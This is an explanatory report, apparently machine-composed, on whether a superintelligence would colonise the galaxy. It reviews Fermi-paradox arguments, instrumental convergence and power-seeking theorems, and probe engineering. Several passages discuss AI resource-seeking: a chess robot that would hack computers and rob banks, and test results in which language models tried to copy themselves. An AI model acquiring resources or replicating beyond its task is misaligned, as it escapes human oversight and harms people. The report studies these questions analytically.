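# Whether an expansionist superintelligence would colonise the galaxy

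## The question and the ideas behind it

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. This report examines the prediction that such an AI would colonise the Milky Way if it came to exist and nobody stopped it. The prediction combines an old argument in astronomy, about why no extraterrestrials are here, with a newer one about what goals machines would have.

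The prediction, in its strongest simple form, rests on the claim that almost any final goal, meaning whatever an agent wants for its own sake, is easier to achieve with more matter and energy. Agents with very different final goals would therefore seek many of the same means, a thesis called instrumental convergence. The Sun is one of 100 billion or more stars in the Galaxy, and a superintelligence could reach the others by launching self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination. (Many writers call these von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (Ellery, 2022) avoids that name because "von Neumann machine" means something else in computer engineering.) Each star that a probe settles becomes a colony with its own industry and AI, and each colony can launch more probes, so the original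 AI only has to build the first few. The Galaxy is old enough for even a slow process of this kind to finish many times over.

The objection starts from the fact that no message can travel faster than light. A signal takes at least one year to cross each light-year, so an AI at the Sun would wait 150,000 years for an answer from the far side of the Galaxy. Colonies that far apart cannot deliberate together. Each would have to decide alone, using whatever values its probe carried, and those values might change. Value drift is gradual, unintended change in what an agent or its successors aim at. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes harmless scout probes that pick up small programming errors over aeons until some of them produce destructive offspring. Delay and drift together would lead to fragmentation, the division of one agent or civilisation into parts that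 decide separately and may want different things. An AI that foresaw this might decline to launch any probes, since every colony is a possible rival.

Much of the dispute concerns the fate of a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top level of a civilisation with no rival able to challenge it. A superintelligence in full control of the solar system would be a singleton, but it is far from obvious that it could remain one across thousands of light-years, or that the expansion depends on it remaining one.

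### Hart, Tipler, and Sagan and Newman

The astronomical half of the argument began with Michael Hart's *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). Hart started from the observation, which he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. He sorted the possible explanations into four groups: interstellar travel is infeasible, the extraterrestrials chose not to come, they have not had time, or they came but we do not observe them. He rejected all four and concluded that we are probably the first civilisation in our Galaxy.

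Hart imagined a species that sends ships at a tenth of the speed of light to the hundred nearest stars, where colonies then send out ships of their own. Without pauses between voyages, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, and pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that. Lack of time could therefore explain Fact A only if the first species to expand began within the last two million years, which Hart thought would be a remarkable coincidence in a Galaxy about ten billion years old. He also allowed that the inhabitants of some planet of Vega might prefer spiritual contemplation to travel. But cultures change and there would be other planets, so an explanation based on motive works only if it covers every civilisation at every stage of its history.

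In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler replaced Hart's colonists with machines. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), he reasoned that a civilisation need build only enough self-replicating probes to be sure that at least one copies itself in another system. It would not have to build any more to reach the remaining stars. He suggested that filling the Galaxy would take 300 million years, which is far longer than Hart's estimate but still short compared with the Galaxy's age. Tipler (1981) published a short version of the argument in *Physics Today*, using his conclusion as the title, *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*.

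Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983, calling his approach "solipsistic" because it made humanity the exception among the stars. They warned that unrestrained replicators would be a danger that advanced civilisations might choose to avoid. Newman and Sagan (1978) had already worked out the mathematics of a slower expansion in *Galactic Civilizations*. They accused Hart of confusing the speed of a ship with the speed of the settlement front, the moving boundary between settled and unsettled stars. A young colony has to gather resources before it can launch anything, and in human history that has taken centuries to millennia. They also doubted that the pressure to expand would persist. At two per cent growth a year, even colonisation at light speed would leave every planet within reach as crowded as Earth after 500 years. Any long-lived society must therefore learn to keep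 its population nearly steady, which leaves it little reason to emigrate.

To model this, they borrowed equations that population biologists use to describe how animals such as muskrats disperse at random over a landscape. With some population growth, the nearest independent civilisation could have reached Earth only if it had lasted more than 30 million years. With zero growth, it would have had to last more than 13 billion years, longer than the Galaxy has existed.

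The reply was right to distinguish the speed of the ships from the speed of the frontier, although Hart had allowed for a short pause. The rest of the reply applies better to people than to machines. A probe with instructions to copy itself and move on does not wait for its planet to fill up, and it has no need to wander at random. Thirty million years is also only about 0.3 per cent of the Galaxy's age. The reply is still right that expansion is neither automatic nor uniform, because some agent at the frontier has to keep wanting it for a very long time.

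### From alien civilisations to AI

Tipler already assumed that the builders of his probes would have a self-replicating constructor with near-human intelligence, one of the assumptions his critics found hard to accept. In the March 1982 letters collected in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, Eric Jones and Barham Smith of Los Alamos asked why any product of Darwinian evolution would hand the Galaxy to "a swarm of sentient machines" when it could send its own genes. Michael Gerver, a fusion researcher, doubted that any species would spend 30 billion dollars on a project that paid off in ten thousand years. The radio astronomer Frank Drake complained of a readiness "to assume the possible to be the inevitable". Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, predicted that the machines would mutate as living things do and might change their motivations, so a wise society would keep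 them within a few hundred parsecs of home (one parsec is 3.26 light-years).

The strength of these objections changes if the expanding party is itself an AI. Jones and Smith's puzzle disappears, because the AI has no genes to send and the machines are its own kind. Gerver's objection is much weaker, since it rests on the impatience of beings with short lives. Drake's becomes a question of whether a superintelligence has any goal that a distant star would help it achieve. Benford's is just as strong as before. It is the modern objection from value drift, which he raised when home computers were a novelty.

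The literature shifted its focus to AI gradually. Miletić (2015), in *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity’s cosmic future*, treated the interstellar probe as an artificial general intelligence (an AI with the breadth of human ability). Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that once AI can run industry beyond its home planet, expansion does not require crewed starships or anything like an empire. He also reports Sergey Popov's contrary view that rational AI might find galactic expansion unattractive if the main motives for it are prestige and romance. Ivliev replies that the AI could still expand to stay safe, observe, and preserve what it values.

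Hart could argue that, among thousands of civilisations, a single exception would be enough to fill the Galaxy. This part of his reasoning does not apply to a prediction about one particular superintelligence, because there is only one AI to consider at the start. Such a prediction needs a reason why that AI would launch.

### Distances, delays and a running case

How much delay matters depends on the colony's distance, and distances vary enormously. The figure for Mars comes from The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*. The other delays follow from the distances, because a signal takes one year to travel each light-year.

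| Destination | Distance from Earth | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | varies with the two orbits | about 4 to 24 minutes |
| Nearest star | 4.2 light-years | 4.2 years |
| Centre of the Galaxy | about 26,000 light-years | about 26,000 years |
| Far edge of the Galaxy's disc | about 75,000 light-years | about 75,000 years |
| Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy | about 2.5 million light-years | about 2.5 million years |

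In the age of sail, human institutions coped with message delays of months. A message to the nearest star would take years, though still less than one working life. A message to the far edge of the galaxy's disc would take many times longer than all of recorded history.

In the example used from here on, a single AI starts at the Sun, in a Galaxy of 100 billion stars whose far edge is 75,000 light-years away. Its probes fly at a tenth of light speed and make hops of 10 light-years, and each colony spends 500 years building up its industry before it launches its own probes. Each step outward therefore takes 600 years, with 100 in flight and 500 in construction. A copying generation is one copying step between the original AI and a given colony, so a colony 100 light-years from the Sun along a straight chain of hops is ten copying generations out.

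None of these numbers is unusual. Hart used a tenth of light speed, and Ellery notes that it is consistent with Daedalus, a 1978 starship design study. Ellery also puts the average distance to the next star at 5 light-years, so hops of 10 light-years skip nearer targets. The build-up time is the least certain input. Five hundred years falls within the range that Newman and Sagan took from human colonies, but a superintelligence with automated factories might need far less time, or might meet unforeseen difficulties. The case is a baseline for comparing arguments, and a reader who doubts an input can change it and see how the result changes.

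### Three outcomes that need separate verdicts

The claim that a superintelligence would colonise the galaxy combines three claims. The first is that the AI's descendants would spread until machines copied from its probes held most of the stars. The second is that they would keep its values, so that even a colony at the galaxy's far edge would pursue the original final goal. The third is that they would act as one agent, with a common plan and no part working against another.

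Any of these can fail while the others hold. A billion colonies could share the same goal but have to make every decision separately. A singleton could stay united while the values of all its parts drifted together. An AI could keep both its values and its unity but never leave the solar system. Existing terms tend to specify one outcome and leave the others open. The economist Robin Hanson calls a civilisation "grabby" if it keeps expanding, visibly changes the space it holds and prevents others from arising there. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) defines grabby civilisations for its model as ones that expand at a common speed and don't die unless another displaces them. This definition doesn't require a government or loyalty to the founders' wishes.

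The most common mistake is to treat an argument against unity as an argument against spread. The Space Review's essay includes the claim that "No single capital can govern across light-speed delay in any ordinary sense." This is very probably true at galactic distances, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence could not colonise the Galaxy. In the running case, suppose the AI at the Sun orders a colony 1,000 light-years away to build nothing more, and sends the order on the day the colony's probe arrives. The order takes 1,000 years to get there. By then the colony has spent 500 years on its industry and launched its own probes, and a daughter colony 10 light-years further on has been at work for 400 years. The AI at the Sun has lost control of the colony, and the delay has removed the only means by which it might have stopped the expansion.

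The essay expects many centres of authority, linked by shared standards, and denies that this means chaos, so it does not draw the mistaken conclusion. Newman and Sagan give a historical parallel. The Phoenicians founded Carthage, the Carthaginians settled ports in Iberia, the Iberians reached America, and the United States sent probes to the planets, which makes American space exploration a fifth-order Phoenician venture. The Phoenician cities declined long ago, and their people had no say in the American space programme. This history shows that an expansion can outlast the unity and most of the purposes of the people who began it, though it cannot prove that machines would behave in the same way.

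Concluding that no one fills the Galaxy because no capital can govern it requires a further premise. Unsupervised colonies might lose interest in launching probes, or fight until none of them can launch, or the original AI might foresee the loss of control and never send the first probe. Any of these might be true, but each needs its own evidence beyond the speed-of-light limit.

Even if probes could reach every star, the original AI might not get what it wanted. If its distant descendants have come to want something else, it may gain nothing from the effort, or end up worse off if they return as competitors.

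The questions are taken in order of how they depend on one another. The AI's goals come first, because without a reason to expand it would stay at home and the other questions wouldn't matter. The next question is how quickly it could settle a galaxy and what resources that would take. After that come the two threats in the objection, which are that colonies light-years apart may be unable to coordinate and that copies may not keep the same values. Those answers are needed to judge whether a far-sighted AI would refuse to launch, or would send an enforcer with every probe. If it does launch and its colonies diverge, the next questions are whether a divided expansion would continue and whether the colonies would destroy one another. The night sky comes last, because the absence of visible alien expansion is evidence only against the kinds of expansion that astronomers could see.

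## Whether the AI's goals give it a reason to expand

Nobody knows what a superintelligence would want, so a prediction that it would settle the Galaxy can't rely on knowing its final goal. The usual argument for such a prediction is instrumental convergence.

### From almost any goal to more resources

The argument starts with an AI that has a goal and makes plans. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) described a system that will "look ahead and envision the consequences of its actions" and then choose the actions most likely to meet its goals. Those actions can include changing itself. An improvement to its software helps for as long as the system runs, so he expected almost all AIs to try to improve themselves. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

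The drive for resources works in the same way. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a robot that only wants to play good chess. The robot needs computers to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a motive to break into computers and rob banks. It would also prefer to get these resources early, so that it can use them for longer and keep others from taking them first.

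The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its present form in 2012. He first claimed that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so a very intelligent AI won't necessarily abandon a trivial aim such as making paperclips. He then defined instrumental convergence as the claim that some things raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026) quotes and criticises this passage in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

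Bostrom applied this directly to space. He argued that an AI with no neighbours would still want more than a modest supply of resources, even though people accumulate wealth partly to impress one another. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backups and defences. Because self-replicating probes would let it reach every star after the first with almost no extra effort, each extra star would need to be only slightly useful to be worth reaching.

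He applied the argument even to an AI that cares about nothing beyond its home planet. It could still use distant matter to build computers that work out better ways of running the planet, and to build stronger defences around it. Each addition might bring much less benefit than the last, but it might also take much less effort, so the AI might never reach a point where stopping was better. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips might never reach that point either. After making them, it could keep checking the count, because some small chance of error always remains.

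This argument is much stronger for near stars than for far ones. In the running case, a computer at the first colony, 10 light-years away, would take 20 years, plus computing time, to answer a question from Earth. A computer 1,000 light-years away would take at least 2,000 years. Guards stationed there would learn of an attack on Earth a thousand years late and need another ten thousand to arrive. Most of a civilisation that expands between galaxies faster than 0.26 of light speed could never signal home, according to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), so those parts could not help at all. For an AI that cares only about its home, a remote colony is useful mainly as an archive or to keep others from settling there. Bostrom's argument requires only that this value exceed that of the resources used to settle there.

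### What the theorems prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model the resource argument mathematically. They divide a universe into regions. At each step, an agent acts in every region and draws on a common pool of resources. Some actions are available only if the agent allots the right resources to them. The agent values the final state of each region, and its utility is the sum of those values.

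They then ask what the agent does in a region whose state it doesn't care about. They define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for that region that may borrow resources but always returns them, and that produces something new along the way. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually return the energy used to make them. If a cheap lunch is compatible with some optimal plan for the rest of the universe, then at least one optimal plan extracts resources from the region (Theorem 1). If those resources would allow a better result than the agent could get without the region, then every optimal plan extracts resources there (Theorem 2). This holds even if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most the agent could lose by disturbing it (Theorem 3).

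In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit to the value it prefers. It burns all the bits in a region it doesn't care about, except possibly one, provided that enough bits elsewhere still need flipping. They also describe how to model space travel, by keeping a region closed until the agent has spent the resources needed to get there. If every star is a region, Theorem 2 closely resembles the prediction that a superintelligence would settle the Galaxy.

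But the theorem applies only if extra resources let the agent do better than it could without them, which is the point in dispute. If an AI can already achieve the best possible outcome with one star, only Theorem 1 applies, and it implies only that taking the other stars would be no worse than leaving them. The model leaves out impatience, because only the final state counts. It also lets the agent use resources in one place a single step after gaining them in another, which no AI could do with the output of a star 1,000 light-years away. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that their agent is a perfect maximiser outside its environment, and that the model handles other powerful agents only crudely.

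Alexander Turner and colleagues took a different route in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which Thorstad restates in simplified form. Their agent moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward in each, and rewards shrink by a factor γ with every step into the future. They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across the reward functions it might turn out to have:

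Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × expected value of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the best course of action available from *s*. Subtracting R(s), the reward for *s* itself, leaves only the rewards the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by taking any set of rewards and shuffling them among the states. Suppose the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of all the futures open from another. Then the first state has at least as much power as the second under at least half of the shuffles. A second theorem extends this result to actions and shows that keeping more options open tends to be optimal. In their example, an agent can enter a room with several routes, a room with fewer, or a shutdown state it can never leave. Most shuffles favour the first room over the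 second, and either room over shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjectured from this, but did not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The theorem supports being able to launch a probe, but implies very little about when, or whether, to launch one. Launching doesn't necessarily leave an AI with more options. An AI that doesn't launch this century can launch in the next, whereas an AI whose colonies are already launching probes of their own may be unable to stop them. Waiting keeps both options open, except that starlight goes to waste in the meantime and a rival might arrive first.

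### What the critics deny

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an AI would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He finds that rational planning favours choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the AI's present desires, and choices that leave it more options later. He does not find that it favours acquiring resources. Defenders of convergence have objected that his models contain no action resembling the gathering of resources. If so, the models could hardly have shown a preference for it. The biases he does find count both for and against launching a colony, which would protect the AI against disaster at home but also add a long series of copies whose desires may change.

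Thorstad argues that Bostrom's definition conflates two claims. Even if some means would help an agent reach a wide range of goals, it doesn't follow that a wide range of agents will pursue those means, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

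Part of this objection doesn't apply to settling uninhabited star systems. Thorstad doesn't rob the bank because it would harm other people, but an uninhabited system has nobody to harm. An AI with enough scruples to leave humanity in charge of Earth could settle the rest of the Galaxy without violating them, and might do so on humanity's behalf. His point about degree still applies. Most people want more money than they have, but few devote their lives to getting as much as possible.

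He also objects to the counting in Turner's theorems. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a big network of harmless states, all connected to each other, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most shuffles of the rewards favour going there. If a real AI would go, one could neutralise it by providing a Dreamland. If it would instead notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then counting states tells us little about behaviour. The same doubt applies to a Galaxy of 100 billion stars, because to an AI that wants one particular thing done well at home, most of those stars may be as alike as the states in Dreamland.

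Thorstad also denies that the AI could easily have had a shuffled goal. Someone who would help an old lady across the street, for example, isn't just lucky not to prefer robbing her. An AI's goals depend on its training, which the theorem doesn't model. This objection seems right, and it limits the theorems to cases where we really don't know the AI's goals.

Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis that power is a convergent goal in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He drops the assumption that an agent adds up rewards over time, and lets it have any preferences over a finite set of outcomes. He models ignorance of its goals by drawing its preferences at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance and rules out no possible set of preferences. Power is a convergent goal in this setting, but no measure of power ranks every pair of options. Two options can leave an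 agent powerful in different ways, and comparing them then requires knowing what it wants. Tarsney finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

The AI in the running case is in about as strong a position as any agent could be, so the thesis should be most useful there. Even so, comparing power alone may not settle whether launching is better than staying home. The AI would have more power holding the Galaxy through obedient colonies than holding one star, but if the colonies didn't obey, it would have given up an unchallenged position to become one of billions of rivals. That risk is a reason to stay home, and it needs separate treatment.

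Tests on existing AI models add a little evidence. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced a set of tasks to detect instrumental reasoning in language models, and reported cases in which a model told to make money tried to copy itself. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons, although a reply to one hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the power to act. Results like the copying attempts show that instrumental reasoning can appear in trained systems without anyone asking for it. However, those systems were pursuing short tasks set by people, and the resources in question were things like money and computer access, so the results are almost no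 evidence about whether a later system would have a goal that a star 1,000 light-years away could help it achieve.

### How much a second star is worth

AIs that all find more resources useful can still value them very differently. Suppose an AI values only the number of stars it holds, *n*, and consider three ways its satisfaction might grow with *n*. With a linear goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, every star adds the same amount. With a logarithmic goal, each doubling of its holdings adds roughly the same amount. The bounded goal in the table is a task that the AI has a 99 per cent chance of completing with one star's resources, and each further star cuts the remaining chance of failure by a factor of a hundred.

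| Goal | Value of *n* stars | Home star alone | Gain from a second star | Whole Galaxy | Highest risk of losing everything worth taking for the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | n | 1 | 1 | 100 billion | 99.999999999% |
| Logarithmic | log₂(1 + n) | 1 | 0.58 | about 36.5 | about 97% |
| Bounded | 1 − 0.01ⁿ | 0.99 | 0.0099 | almost exactly 1 | about 1% |

In the last column, the AI must choose between keeping its home star for certain and a gamble that brings either the whole Galaxy or nothing. The linear AI would accept almost any odds. It would also have reason to expand beyond the Galaxy. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, reports his estimate that the matter and energy reachable through space colonisation could support at least 10^85 computational operations, equivalent to 10^58 emulated human lives.

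The logarithmic AI is nearly as reckless, which is somewhat surprising given its diminishing returns. The Galaxy is so large that even this AI values it more than 36 times as much as home. Only the bounded AI behaves differently. It already has nearly all it wants, so it would refuse an expansion that carried more than about a one per cent risk of ruin.

All three AIs prefer more stars to fewer if acquiring them takes no resources and carries no risk. For the bounded AI, the second star removes most of the remaining chance of failure, and after ten stars that chance is one in 10^20. It has a good reason to settle a few neighbouring systems but an extremely weak one to go further, so whether its probes go further depends on the instructions it gives them. If it sees no harm in continuing, it may not tell them to stop.

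Designers might try to exploit the difference. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers building AI systems whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy, so that they gain more from cooperation than from aggression. The economist Herbert Simon proposed a version of this idea in 1956, in which agents accept any plan good enough to pass some threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would be safe, because building a second AI that pursues the goal without limit is an excellent way to pass the threshold, so the agent could still accept a plan that fills the Galaxy.

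### Impatience

So far the AI has valued a payoff equally whenever it arrives. Suppose instead that it discounts the future at a constant yearly rate *r*, so that a payoff *t* years away keeps a share e^(−rt) of its value. In the running case, the first colony finishes its industry 600 years after launch. A payoff at that date keeps about 0.25 per cent of its value at a rate of 1 per cent a year, and about 55 per cent at 0.1 per cent. The payoff from a colony 100 light-years out arrives after 6,000 years. It keeps about 0.25 per cent of its value at the lower rate and about one part in 10^26 at the higher rate, which is effectively nothing.

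The project can still be worthwhile after losing 99.75 per cent of the payoff, because the payoff is so big. Carl Shulman later argued that interstellar settlement could be a worthwhile investment at present market interest rates, provided that probes were fast and colonies quick to build. He estimated that a mission would use about a millionth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface in a year. The Sun's total output is more than a billion times as large as the amount that reaches the Earth's surface, so a colony that captured all the light of a similar star would collect, every year, about 2 × 10^15 times the energy used to send its probe.

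At a 1 per cent discount rate, an endless income is worth 100 years of that income on the day it starts. Even if the first colony's income starts after 600 years, it is worth about 500 trillion times the energy invested. The investment breaks even at a discount rate of a little over 6 per cent. If the mission took a million times more energy, the break-even rate would fall only to about 4 per cent. These figures leave out everything the mission needs other than energy, and they assume that energy at the colony is worth as much to the AI as energy at home.

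That second assumption is the weaker one. Shulman's answer is that colonies could transmit research results and designs home, but they would have to be willing to. If the colonists treat the Solar System as just another trading partner, a private investor gets little special benefit from having paid for the voyage. A singleton has no other investors to worry about, but it still needs its colonies to stay loyal, or at least to keep doing something it values.

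If an AI with a constant discount rate finds its first launch worthwhile, it will also find later launches worthwhile on the same terms, however far it has already spread. This holds even though the value it places today on remote stars shrinks exponentially with distance, while the number within reach grows much more slowly. Bostrom pointed out that, for a probe launched 100 million years from now, discounting shrinks the value of the resources the probe uses by the same factor as the value of what it gains. The balance between them is therefore the same as it is today, and each colony faces the same 600-year wait that the AI at the Sun faced.

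High returns at home are a better reason to hold back for a time. Shulman notes that a robotic economy with the whole Solar System to exploit might double in months, and during that growth an impatient AI would do better to build another factory than a starship. But such growth soon uses up the Solar System. A goal with a deadline gives a more lasting reason not to expand. An AI that cares only about the next hundred years gains nothing from a colony that needs 600, even if the probe takes few resources to build.

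### Waiting for the cold, or staying compact

Some writers think an advanced intelligence would have better uses for its time than expansion. The boldest version is the aestivation hypothesis (aestivation is the summer equivalent of hibernation), which Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković published in 2017. It relies on Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. The universe cools as it expands, so a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible could store its energy until the far future and, by their estimate, carry out up to 10^30 times as many operations with it.

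Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that this misapplies the physics. A computer can dump its unwanted disorder into the vast systems in the present universe that are still far from maximum disorder, instead of into the background radiation. These systems can absorb it one bit for one bit at any temperature. Waiting doesn't improve that rate, so the sleepers wouldn't gain the benefit that Sandberg and his co-authors proposed. The reply is probably correct, since it includes an explicit model and Bennett helped to found the thermodynamics of computing.

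Who is right about the aestivation hypothesis hardly matters to the question of expansion, because the hypothesis concerns when to use resources and gives no reason to leave them to others. Under the hypothesis, civilisations first take control of a large volume of space, then sleep while guarding it. If energy saved for later were worth 10^30 times as much, every year of starlight radiated into empty space would be a huge loss, and a patient AI would want to reach those stars as quickly as it could.

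Ćirković and Robert Bradbury argued in 2006 that intelligences devoted to computing would drift towards the outer Galaxy, where it is colder. John Smart goes further in his transcension hypothesis, which Ivliev summarises as the idea that advanced civilisations move inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computing, and have no use for outward colonisation.

These ideas are right that a mind spread over a larger distance thinks more slowly. Light crosses the Earth in about four hundredths of a second, but takes ten years to reach the first colony in the running case. Distant computers therefore contribute very little to a goal that needs one long chain of reasoning, where each step depends on the last. But many goals are easy to split into parts that can be worked on separately. An AI searching for a proof can assign different candidates to each star, and a paperclip maximiser doesn't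 need its paperclips in one place. Even an AI that does all its thinking in one compact core can benefit from backups elsewhere. Smart's hypothesis would stop an expansion only if the AI cared about nothing except the density of its own thought and had no interest in protecting it, which is a very specific goal to predict for an AI we know nothing about.

### Why a cheap launch matters so much

Bostrom listed several reasons why a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped. It might have no use for the technology, or the benefit might not justify the resources required, perhaps because the singleton is impatient. A final goal or a binding promise might forbid developing it. The singleton might also worry that the technology would destabilise the singleton itself.

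The first two depend heavily on how much of the AI's resources a starship takes. An AI that would spend only a billionth of its resources to gain another star won't build a starship that takes a hundredth of them, but it will build one that takes a trillionth. Ivliev, whose estimates of the cost per probe are very low, concludes that expansion becomes "too useful, inexpensive, and rational for all civilizations to refuse". That conclusion is about all civilisations, and one AI might be an exception. But if launching takes so few resources, mere satisfaction or mild impatience isn't enough to keep an AI at home, and it has to see some actual harm in launching.

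The remaining reasons on Bostrom's list are harms of that kind, and they would still apply if a probe took no resources to build or launch. An AI that wants the stars left untouched would still object to settling them. A promise to humanity not to leave the Solar System is just as binding when leaving is easy. Fear of creating rivals may even grow as launches become easier, because the colonies will be able to launch more easily too.

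A real superintelligence would probably have many goals. Thorstad says agents generally do, and he thinks this makes them more moderate. It might on Earth, where almost anything an AI did would affect something else it cared about. But what it did in distant, empty star systems may not affect most of its goals. A single goal that gave it a slight reason to use those systems would then be enough for it to expand, unless another goal gave it a reason not to. If an AI could launch spacecraft using almost none of its resources, whether it expanded would therefore depend less on how strongly it wanted more resources than on whether any of its values gave it a reason not to take them.

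## How quickly and cheaply a galaxy could be settled

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) made the best-known estimate of the energy and material an AI would need to launch its probes. Their target was much larger than the Milky Way and included every galaxy that a probe could still reach despite the expansion of the universe. They concluded that a few decades of construction and a few hours of the Sun's energy output could be enough.

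### From Mercury to every reachable galaxy

The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting a star. Armstrong and Sandberg propose building the swarm from Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels to power the mining. They assume that a tenth of the available energy goes into launching material into space, that half of the planet's material is usable for collectors, and that turning rock into a working collector takes five years. Finished collectors beam power back to the mine. Under these assumptions, the first square kilometre of panels would launch enough material in five years to build several hundred more square kilometres. Mercury would be gone after 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four.

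Each probe has to deliver a replicator, a machine that copies itself. Armstrong and Sandberg give it a mass of 30 grams and compare it to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, based on a self-reproducing probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on very cautious assumptions. Freitas's probe would need 500 years to copy itself, the same as the build-up time in the running case.

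Coilguns, long rows of electromagnets that accelerate a projectile, would launch the probes, so no probe would carry fuel for its departure. It would need fuel to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg use the relativistic rocket equation, which can be rearranged to give the launch mass:

launch mass / arriving mass = exp[artanh(v/c) ÷ (u/c)]

Here v is the cruising speed, u the exhaust speed and c the speed of light. The paper assumes that a fusion rocket has a u of about 8 per cent of light speed, so stopping 30 grams from 80 per cent of light speed takes a launch mass of nearly 15 tonnes. It also considers fission, antimatter, and probes with no braking rocket, which the expansion of the universe would slow down on the way to the most distant galaxies. It allows two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 99 per cent of light speed, because at that speed a collision with a dust grain of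 about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe.

| Braking method | Cruising speed (share of c) | Reachable galaxies | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

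The launch time is how long the swarm would take to collect the launch energy if it did nothing else. The six hours in the title is the longest launch time among the four cases with a 30-gram replicator, and 11,400 years is the longest among all the cases.

### Which parts are physics

The Sun's output, the energy needed to reach a given speed and the rocket equation are well-established physics, but the 30-gram replicator, the launcher and the engine are engineering extrapolations. Armstrong and Sandberg justify these with two assumptions: people will eventually be able to do anything that nature already does, and any task that can be performed can be automated. Nobody has built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself from raw rock. A superintelligence would presumably be better than human engineers at building one, but that doesn't show how small or reliable the machine could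 be.

Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions concern rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust. Their results depend exponentially on both. If the fusion exhaust were half as fast, the launch mass would rise from 15 tonnes to about 6 million tonnes, and the six hours would become roughly 280 years. If there were ten times as much dust, the AI would have to send several hundred trillion probes, instead of 40, to be reasonably sure that one reached the farthest galaxies. The least believable step in the plan is probably that the rocket uses its own structure as propellant, so a fusion engine that starts at about 750 kilograms must keep working while it consumes itself.

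A later essay, *[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization*, criticises the strategy more than the engineering. An inert probe must land in a galaxy, build an industry and launch a second wave. A probe that gathered material and copied itself in flight could arrive as a swarm and settle the whole galaxy at once, so it might overtake an inert probe that had left thousands of years earlier. One commenter replied that a probe must accelerate any material it collects to its own speed, which takes an enormous amount of energy. The reply seems right, and the essay's author agreed that the energy requirement was huge but still expected self-copying probes to win.

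Most of these difficulties are smaller if the AI settles only the Milky Way. In the running case, probes fly at a tenth of light speed. A fusion rocket can stop from that speed with a launch mass only 3.3 times the mass that arrives, instead of about 450,000 times. A dust grain would have to be about 1,200 times heavier to do the same damage as at 99 per cent of light speed, although there is much more dust inside a galaxy than between galaxies. If the AI doesn't trust the acorn comparison and sends a 500-tonne replicator to each of 100 billion stars, collecting the energy would take about two weeks with the same swarm and launcher efficiency, and the probes would use half a millionth of Mercury's mass. If only one probe in a thousand survived, and the AI sent a thousand to every star to compensate, collecting the energy would take 37 years.

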